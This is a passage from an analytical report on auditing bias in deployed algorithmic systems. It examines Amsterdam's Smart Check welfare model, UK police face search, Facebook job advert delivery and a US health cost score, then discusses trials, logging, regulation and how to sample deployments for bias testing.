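Recruiters may not follow a ranking closely either. In a 2026 study by Alessandro Fabris and colleagues, which involved fewer applications per job, people shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time. If a model recommends 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, for example, the ratio of the two rates is 0.67. If recruiters consider everyone the model recommends and a random quarter of the rest, they consider 70% of White applicants and 55% of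 Black applicants, and the ratio rises to 0.79.

pymetrics clients probably looked at far fewer of the applicants whom the models did not recommend, because their positions attracted so many applications. How many they considered, and from which groups, would be in each employer's own recruitment records, not in the vendor's.

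## Cases in which use exposed the bias, and cases in which the records did

Few vendors have opened their records to researchers as pymetrics did. Most other evidence about bias in use comes from single cases, which become public only when a journalist, researcher or regulator investigates a system and publishes the result. These cases are not a representative sample. If a reviewer notices a biased input in a design document and the developer removes it before release, the public seldom hears of it. Bias in use also goes unreported if no one compares results across groups. An auditor therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how often document reviews miss bias. But for each case, an auditor can check what the documents contained and whether a careful reader could have predicted the problem.

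### Smart Check on paper

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The most detailed analysis is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The newsroom designed its own tests for the analysis, and the city ran them on the real data. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the history of the project.

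The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to the inputs. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations.

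The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so if caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn to do the same. The city also admitted that the label it was trying to predict, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation.

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and each approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. Of the bodies consulted, only the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, refused to approve it. The council wrote in March 2022 that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its earlier feedback had led the city to drop some inputs, including age.

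An auditor would have found little missing from this file. It was far more complete than the model cards in the surveys, and it included a bias test of the human process the model was meant to replace. Providers rarely have such a test.

### The test, the correction and the pilot

The city had to choose a measure of fairness before it could test for bias. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

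| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was defensible, and an auditor could have questioned it because it was on file.

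To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

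The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people of Western nationality and less to people of non-Western nationality, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and cases that merited investigation. On the same earlier applications, the retrained model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. The city corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew on a different measure, the false positive rate.

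In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a comparison the city had not made. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying the applications that merited investigation. In late November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot.

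Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, is titled *Researchworthiness* and lists the model as out of use. But it still includes the claims that the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics, meaning more equally than caseworkers did, and that it is better than staff at choosing applications. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended, but it includes no results from the pilot.

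The claim was probably accurate when the city wrote it, since it fits the tests on earlier applications. An auditor who relied on the entry would have approved the model for a reason that the pilot had undermined. But Lighthouse Reports found that the city's internal reports largely agreed with its own analysis. An auditor with access to those reports after the pilot could therefore have learned of the reversal from documents, though only because the city had measured the results of use.

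### Could the reversal be chance?

A pilot with 1,600 applications is small for comparing groups. Suppose half of the applicants were women. The significance test that Bommasani and colleagues applied to each pymetrics position then gives these results for a 22% difference:

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | z |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 1.40 |
| 15% | 18.3% | 1.77 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 2.12 |
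| 30% | 36.6% | 2.80 |

The difference is significant (z of at least 1.96) only if the model wrongly flagged more than about 18% of the men. For the original model, the shares in the earlier table were 14% and 18%, and the pilot version seems to have flagged too many people, which would raise the shares. The gap between women and men is therefore borderline. Lighthouse Reports also compared applicants on eight characteristics. Even if the model had been fair on all eight and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one looked significant.

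Some evidence on the other side is that the pilot was biased in the same directions as the caseworkers' errors, against women and against Dutch nationals. A real feature of Amsterdam's applicants, or of how staff judge them, could produce the same pattern both times. But two directions would also both match by chance one time in four, so this is only weak evidence.

If the true shares were 15% and 18.3%, the city would have needed about 2,000 applicants of each sex, two and a half times the size of the pilot, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team wanted about 12 more months, which would probably have been enough at the pilot's pace, but more people would have been wrongly investigated in the meantime. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. His statement fits the evidence, because the pilot removed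 the grounds for claiming that the model was fair without proving that it was biased against women.

If the reversal was real, its cause is unclear. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021 and 2022. The files did contain evidence of a different problem, which was that the model was likely to flag too many people. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will tend to over-flag, and Lighthouse Reports suspects that the 0.56 threshold was too low. A careful reader could have predicted the extra investigations from the gap between those two rates, but not which groups would face more of them.

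Lighthouse Reports' figures also have limits. The city gave the journalists only totals, which they had to trust. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

### Face search in the UK police

A laboratory measured the bias in the British police's face-search software and found that it depends heavily on one setting. The Police National Database contains about 19 million photographs of people police have detained. An officer can submit a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and Cognitec's software returns the most similar photographs. A trained operator and an investigator then check each possible match. Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test.

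The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, which published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used pictures of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, which included equal numbers from six groups. The software returns a match when the similarity between two faces reaches a set threshold. Some searches were for people in the database, and the rest were for people who were not in it, so any match in those searches was false.

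| Threshold | Right person found | False match: White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.80, a search with a Black woman's picture was about 100 times as likely to return a false match as one with a White woman's. At 0.70 it was only five times as likely, but the gap between the two false match rates grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. A reader who looked only at the ratio would mistake the worst setting for the fairest. The ratio of 100 is also imprecise because its denominator is very small.

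At 0.90 there were no false matches for anyone, but a different gap appeared. The software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people.

These results are of limited use to an auditor who does not know which threshold the police use. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe how the threshold changed. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and their national council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The change also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month. The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the current setting.

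A reader can partly work out how often the software wrongly matched Black women in police use by comparing two documents. According to the Home Office's *Summary*, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate reaches 99% only at threshold settings of about 0.80 or lower. If the Home Office took its figure from this test, police were using a setting at which at least one in ten searches for a Black woman outside the database returned a false match. The *Summary* describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances", a phrase that does not convey how common these false matches could be.

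Even the full table does not give the error rates in use. The police database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which creates more chances for a false match. Its mix of people is also different, and real pictures are often worse. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, but police lost three quarters of their possible matches when the council raised it. Perhaps most of the lost matches were false, or perhaps blurred images from security cameras score much lower than the test pictures. Choosing the best threshold depends heavily on knowing which, and that evidence would have to come from police records.

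The mix of suspects also affects who is harmed. A false match puts at risk the person whose photograph the search returns, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear in false top matches at a threshold of 0.70 if suspects had the same mix as people arrested. Black women would make up 9% of these matches, compared with 1% of arrests in the figures it used, and Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests. The laboratory concluded that the mix of suspects can matter more than the bias of the algorithm.

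Wilding and Boffey write that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the police inspectorate will examine whether any wrongful arrests have, or are likely to have, taken place.

The records therefore exposed this bias. Home Office tests had found more false matches for women as early as 2022, but the findings had not been disclosed, and the setting that determined how large the bias was in practice was missing. An auditor also needed the documents for the version police were using. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police were running version 5.5 when the current one was 5.9, and that Cognitec says its later upgrades significantly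 reduced bias. Good results for version 5.9 would not have applied to the police's searches.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and says it can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, sets out government plans for a law on police use of such technology and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

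### Job adverts that nobody aimed at men

With Facebook's job adverts, the deployer's own records could look entirely fair. The campaign group Global Witness bought adverts for real vacancies and asked Facebook to show them to adults in a given country, without specifying sex. Facebook's system decided which adults saw them. In the group's 2021 UK test, men made up 96% of those who saw an advert for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses.

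Similar tests in other countries led to two rulings in 2025. In February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users. In October, the French Defender of Rights, a public equality watchdog, found indirect discrimination in France. Neither ruling is legally binding. An auditor who read an employer's instructions to Facebook would have found no mention of sex. A description of the delivery system, which favours people likely to click, would have given the auditor a reason to run a test like Global Witness's, but would not have revealed a split of 96 to 4.

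### A health score that predicted cost

The design record documented the cause of one of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias. Many US hospitals used a commercial risk score to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

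The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. Around that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those above the cut-off instead of 17.7%.

The bias arose because developers had trained the model to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore rate Black patients as healthier than they are.

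Someone who read that the target was cost, and who knew that Black Americans tend to receive less care for the same illness, could have predicted the direction of this bias without seeing any patient records. The usual table of accuracy by race would have been falsely reassuring, because the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. To find the bias, an auditor had to question the use of cost as the target.

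Obermeyer and colleagues needed diagnoses and laboratory results to measure the size of the bias, and they noted that outside researchers rarely get such data for an algorithm in use. They also trained new models on the hospital's data to see how much the choice of prediction target mattered. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic illnesses.

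The developer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. The developer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Because the bias appeared nationally, it was mainly a design fault rather than a deployment-context bias. A fault in the design would probably have disadvantaged Black patients at most hospitals, and the design record was enough to predict it.

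Bias was even easier to see in the records of older welfare systems. Before Smart Check, Amsterdam and other Dutch cities used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, parenthood, neighbourhood and education as risk factors, according to the Pulitzer Center. In Rotterdam, an algorithm ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. A reader could object to either list of inputs without seeing outcome data. Amsterdam had learned from these cases and left such inputs out of Smart Check, so an auditor who looked only for them would have found nothing wrong.

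### What two public auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the national government's spending and performance, examined nine government algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and found that six failed at least one of its basic requirements. The auditors worked mainly from documentation and interviews, using a framework that covers governance, data and models, privacy, computer security and ethics. They found, for example, that the police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where crimes will happen. The office responsible for identity documents could not verify the quality of an algorithm for assessing passport photographs because an outside supplier had developed it.

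These findings are useful and didn't require anyone to measure outcomes, but they concern missing safeguards. The auditors could establish only that the police did not know how fairly the crime prediction system treated neighbourhoods. A system can also go wrong with safeguards in place. The register entry for Smart Check lists the Court of Audit's framework among those the city followed. Amsterdam checked thoroughly for bias and would have done well on that requirement shortly before the pilot went wrong.

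In a 2024 survey, *Focus on AI in central government*, the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only about 5% were in the public algorithm register. Smart Check's entry was outdated, but most of the systems had no entry for outsiders to read.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited providers of AI recruitment tools and published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all of them in full. Like the Dutch auditors, the ICO relied largely on documents and on what staff told it. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. A manual or a short demonstration reveals this sort of problem, but only an employer's records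 would show whether any recruiter had used the filter.

The ICO also found tools that guessed candidates' sex or ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking. It objected that such guesses were not accurate enough to monitor bias. The earlier screening system with an impact ratio of 0.70, which advanced 50% of men and 35% of women, illustrates why. Suppose the provider guesses sex from names and gets 20% of each group wrong, with equal numbers of men and women applying. The rates it measures are then

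"men": 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.47

"women": 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.38

and the ratio is 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule. The provider could report this figure in good faith. An auditor who read how it had assigned people to groups would know to distrust it, even without the real data. A document review can therefore discredit a reassuring number, and it does this better than it can supply a correct one.

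In its 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the ICO said it would next scrutinise how employers and recruitment platforms use automated decisions. This order is sensible because the first audits looked at providers and did not establish what happened at the deployers.

The ICO's audits of police show how much an audit's scope matters. In August 2025, the ICO (2025) reported a high level of assurance about how two Welsh forces governed their use of facial recognition, including searches of stored photographs. It said its audits concentrate on governance and the handling of personal information and do not assess the technology in detail. Less than four months later, its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of the bias in the national database's software only the week before. She called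 this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

Both statements can be correct, because a force may train its staff well and delete photographs on time while using biased software. But someone who read about "high assurance" in August could easily have taken it to cover bias. By then, the laboratory's results had been available to the government for months. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the final report dates from April 2025, and ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024. An auditor who depends on what an organisation chooses to hand over can miss a bias that has already been documented.

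The ICO has since continued its visits. According to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police had paused its live facial recognition before the auditors arrived, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ICO called on all forces using the technology to follow its recommendations, which include checking accuracy and reducing bias.

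### Which biases leave a trace on paper

In these cases, the records contained a usable warning when the bias came from a documented decision made before release.

| Source of the bias | What a reader could find in the records | What only data from use could add |
|---|---|---|
| A target that stands in for something else, such as cost for need | The target | How many people lose out |
| Inputs closely tied to a group, such as fluency in Dutch | The list of inputs | Their combined effect on each group |
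| A function for filtering candidates by group | The manual | Whether recruiters use it |
| A threshold that the deployer can change | Error rates at several thresholds | The errors at the chosen threshold on real cases |
| No bias check, or a check with guessed groups | The test plan | Whether there is a bias at all |
| A delivery system that learns from clicks | The goal of getting clicks | Who sees which advert |
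| New applicants who differ from earlier ones | At most, a mismatch in overall rates | Which group loses out |

The first two kinds are the least typical of deployment-context bias because they often produce bias wherever a deployer uses the system. The last two arise from the people who encounter the system in use, so the written warning about them is vague. The threshold falls between these. Its effect can appear in documents in advance, as it did in the laboratory's report, but only if the tester tried several settings and the deployer discloses which one it chose.

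A trace of bias in the documentation is also easier to see once the result is known. "Predicts total cost of care" looks damning after Obermeyer and colleagues' study, but many hospitals had bought the score without objecting to it. An auditor reading Smart Check's file with the same suspicion might have picked out the number of addresses an applicant had registered, since recent migrants may have moved more often. That would have suggested a bias against migrants, which the first model did have, but the model in the pilot had the opposite bias.

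## Evidence from use that can be added to a document review

Smart Check's file was unusually complete, but it did not show which group the pilot would put at a disadvantage. An auditor can fill gaps like this with evidence from use. Some of this evidence takes so little effort to provide that an auditor can ask almost any deployer for it, but some depends on a vendor that has little reason to cooperate.

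### Live trials and tests in the deployer's own configuration

In a live trial, a deployer runs the system on real cases for a limited period before relying on it. The auditor learns how groups fare among the people the deployer actually serves, at the threshold it uses. The Amsterdam pilot is good evidence that trials can work, because it led the city to abandon a model that had done well in earlier tests. It also shows that trials can harm people, since some applicants faced investigations they should not have.

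A shadow trial avoids most of this harm. Staff decide every case as before, while the system scores the same cases and nobody acts on the scores. But the auditor learns nothing about how staff respond to scores, and those responses produced the disparities in Kentucky's bail decisions. A deployer could follow a shadow trial with a short live one.

Either kind of trial needs enough people to detect a disparity. In the earlier example, detecting an impact ratio of 0.8 took about 270 people from each group. An employer with 50 applicants a month, half of them women, would have to run the trial for 11 months to reach that number.

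Testing the deployer's configuration is much quicker. The auditor copies the employer's prompt, threshold and filters, then submits résumés that differ only in the candidate's name. This can catch bias that the settings cause, such as the gaps of up to 12 percentage points that Karvonen and Marks produced by adding company details to a prompt. The test mainly requires computing and the auditor's time, and it needs no data on real applicants' race or sex. It misses gaps that come from differences between real applicants. To find those, the auditor can run the employer's past applicants through the current configuration, but must know which group each applicant belongs to.

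Auditors will often have to build these tests themselves. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build such tools. Most of the tools were for setting standards or measuring performance, but interviewees wanted standards better suited to particular contexts. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a later summary of this research, adds that evaluation tools often test models in only one language and out of context.

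### Logs and monitoring

A deployer's logs can connect a system's output to what happened next. For a bias audit, a useful entry contains the date, software version, threshold, score, recommendation and final decision, and the auditor can link it to the person's group. The auditor can then compare selection rates for recommendations and for decisions, and check whether staff override the system more often for one group. Researchers used such records to find the overrides that widened the racial gap in Kentucky and narrowed it in Allegheny County. Detailed logs are cheap to store, but they create a privacy risk for everyone in them.

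Monitoring means calculating these rates repeatedly to detect changes in applicants or software. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* argues that auditors should treat this as a continuing statistical problem, estimating the risk that a system is violating a fixed constraint, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8, and intervening when that risk becomes too high. It is a position paper without new outcome data, so it offers a rationale for monitoring but no evidence that monitoring reduces bias.

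Frequent testing produces false alarms. Suppose an employer with a fair system runs a significance test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The employer could divide the 5% equally among the twelve tests, but each test would then need about 470 people from each group instead of 270. The paper recommends using statistical methods designed for data that arrive over time, which may require fewer people.

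The deployer should also choose its measure of fairness before looking at the results, because otherwise it could report whichever measure looked better. The paper cites the dispute over COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positive rates. The developer, relying on the same data, replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score implied a similar chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

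### Complaints and outside researchers

Complaints can alert an auditor to problems nobody thought to test for, and collecting them takes few resources. A cluster of complaints is a good reason to examine a deployment first. But most people see only their own case, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of fairness. At the employer that advanced 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the 65 rejected women would have no way of knowing either rate. Ojewale and colleagues found several databases of AI incidents, but these mostly record harm after it has happened, often from second-hand reports, and may not include its cause.

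Giving outside researchers access has the best record of finding hidden bias, since it revealed the 82 pymetrics positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues published their contract with the company, and other researchers could copy much of it. The company has no veto, but it gets 30 days to review a paper and can delay publication by up to another 30 days to apply for a patent. If the findings are negative, it can start fixing the problem and have the paper mention this. However, the university cannot share the data without the company's consent, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

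Such contracts require a willing vendor. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings may discourage others from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider making access mandatory, following the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million EU users to give researchers access. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually admit only people who are "willing to say nice things" about the technology. A journalist in the same study preferred to analyse outputs from outside because the view from inside can be very limited.

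### What the EU AI Act will supply

Three articles of the AI Act could produce evidence from use. They will apply to hiring, welfare and the other listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Who can see the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months | The deployer, and authorities on request; the provider receives reports |
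| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Before first use, assess who the system will affect and how it could harm them | The market surveillance authority; the public can see a summary for many public bodies |
| 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | The provider, and authorities on request |

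None of these articles gives a private auditor a right to the results, so the auditor's contract has to provide for access.

The Act does not require logs to record a person's sex or ethnicity, so an auditor can test for bias only if the deployer can link the logs to other data. The minimum period for keeping logs is also only six months. In that time, an employer with 1,000 applicants a year, half of them women, would log only 250 people of each sex, slightly fewer than the 270 in the earlier example.

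Article 27 covers a city's welfare office but not an ordinary private employer that screens applicants. Deployers write the assessment before they start using the system, so it predicts harm instead of measuring it. But it describes the people they will use the system on, and an authority that collects these assessments would have a partial list of deployments to sample from.

Article 72 does not specifically require providers to obtain selection rates from each deployer, but Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. A provider could request those rates in its instructions, along with the dates and the number of people in each group.

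### What US states require

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers of AI systems to take steps to prevent discrimination, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Developers would have had to disclose known discrimination risks to the state attorney general within 90 days, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, before the law took effect, and the state replaced the law in May.

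The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Deployers must keep records for three years, notify people that they use automated tools and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. They must also offer human review where commercially reasonable. The act does not require them to test for bias. Their records need only demonstrate compliance with the act, for example through version numbers and change logs, so they might lack results broken down by group. Colorado's discrimination laws still apply.

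These records could still help an auditor. Version numbers show whether the provider's test report describes the software in use, and requests for human review may leave a record of decisions that staff reversed. But only the attorney general can enforce the act. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, legislators gave the department $46,190 and assumed it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post.

The details were unsettled this autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. He asks for a delay of at least twelve months and a published estimate of the costs. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could postpone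 the act.

California's employment rules are more useful for measuring outcomes. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data on applicants and the resulting decisions. Employers do not have to run bias tests, but in a discrimination case a court can consider whether they did, how good and recent the tests were, and how they responded to the results. Employers therefore have a reason to test their own use of a system instead of relying on the vendor's report.

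California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when a system makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, and exempt many smaller companies. Businesses must generally offer an opt-out or a human appeal, but they don't have to if a hiring tool only assesses ability to do the job and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This exception gives them another reason to test their tools.

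### Drawing deployments first and people second

A vendor's auditor can rarely test every customer, and a random sample of people from all customers combined would hide differences between them. A better plan has two stages:

1. List all deployments, and compare the list with invoices or access logs to find missing ones.
2. Group them by the people they affect and by settings such as the threshold, prompt and software version.
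3. Draw deployments from every group, taking a larger share of the unusual ones.
4. Within each chosen deployment, compare selection rates for enough people from each demographic group, and separately for each large position.

Suppose a vendor has 200 customers, and its system is biased at 10 of them. An auditor draws 20 customers at random, leaving 180 outside the sample. The chance that all ten biased deployments are among those 180 is

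(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) = 0.34

So the sample has a 66% chance of including at least one. The auditor would have to draw 51 customers to raise that to 95%.

Grouping can do this more cheaply. Suppose 50 customers are unusual, because they changed the threshold or recruit from a very different population, and the auditor draws 15 of them and 5 of the other 150. The result depends on how well "unusual" predicts bias:

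| Sample of 20 customers | Biased deployments among the 50 unusual customers | Chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any number | 66% |
| 15 unusual, 5 ordinary | 8 of 10 | 96% |
| 15 unusual, 5 ordinary | 2 of 10 | 63% |
| 15 unusual, 5 ordinary | 0 of 10 | 30% |

Favoring unusual customers in the sample helps a lot if the auditor is roughly right about what makes a deployment risky, and loses little if bias is spread about evenly. It works badly if bias occurs only at ordinary customers, so the auditor should still sample some of them, and should use complaints and documents to decide what counts as unusual.

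A test can miss the bias in a deployment that the sample includes. If the test within each deployment has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the chance of finding at least one biased deployment falls from 66% to 57% for the random sample, and from 96% to 91% for the best case in the table. The 20 tests require 10,800 people, at about 270 from each of two groups per test. Spreading the same number evenly over all 200 customers would give 27 people from each group per customer, far too few to detect a ratio of 0.8 reliably.

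Even if every deployment is fair, twenty tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The auditor should therefore repeat any positive test on new data before accusing a customer of bias.

The auditor also has to weight the results. Suppose the tests confirm bias at 3 of the 15 unusual customers sampled and at none of the 5 ordinary ones. That is 15% of the sample, but each unusual customer sampled represents only about 3.3 customers, so the estimate is 10 biased deployments out of 200, or 5%. This estimate is very uncertain, because even if 66 of the 150 ordinary customers had a biased deployment, a sample of five would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

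### Missing data, small groups and cost

Deployers who do not know applicants' race or sex can find out most accurately by asking, with a voluntary form that recruiters cannot see. Many people may not answer. Race was missing for about 60% of applicants in the pymetrics records, although some may not have been asked, because employers could stop the company from asking. An auditor can follow up with a random sample of those who did not answer, which costs less than contacting everyone and narrows the range of possible ratios.

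Auditors can also infer race. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1% of all Black residents and 0.25% of everyone else. The probability that the applicant is Black is

(0.30 × 0.01) / (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.0025) = 0.63

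This assumes that, within each racial group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. It also requires census tables of race by surname, which many countries do not have.

Errors in inferred groups usually make gaps look smaller, but an auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it. In the earlier example, guessing sex wrongly for 20% of each group turned selection rates of 0.50 and 0.35 into 0.47 and 0.38. The true gap is the measured one divided by 1 − 2 × 0.2:

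0.09 / 0.6 = 0.15

A small survey in which applicants state their sex would reveal the method's error rate. Correcting for that rate fails if the errors are related to the outcome, for example if the method more often misclassifies Black applicants who live in mostly White, richer areas and the system favours those applicants.

Both asking and guessing create sensitive records, including guesses about people who chose not to answer. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act address this in a new Article 4a (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers and deployers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The European Parliament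 and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies extending the permission to deployers by noting that their actions can cause bias too. The article does not require deployers to look for bias.

Another condition forbids other parties from accessing the data, which may exclude an outside auditor. The auditor could instead send the deployer a program to run on the data and get back only totals, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam. This protects people's privacy, but the auditor has to trust the deployer's data.

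Small groups are harder to assess. Combining several years of data from one employer is usually better than combining data from several employers, provided the software and settings stayed the same. If an auditor needs 140 members of a small group to compare it with a large number of other applicants, an employer that attracts 70 a year would have enough after two years. If this takes too long, the auditor can swap names on test applications and state that the real selection rates remain uncertain.

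A vendor could require its customers, by contract, to report how many people in each group applied and advanced. Vendors object that they cannot see their customers' decisions, but these counts would be enough without individual records. The vendor should ask for separate counts of the system's recommendations and the employer's decisions, because otherwise it could not tell whether a gap between groups came from its software or from recruiters.

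The cost to small deployers is a serious concern, and the two-stage plan puts most of it on the vendor and its auditor. In the example, 180 of the 200 customers would only keep records and send in counts. An employer with 40 applicants a year could not produce a meaningful ratio alone, so the auditor would have to combine its data with data from employers that have similar applicants and settings. Exempting small employers entirely would save them money but also remove them from the sampling frame, so the auditor could draw no conclusion about their applicants.
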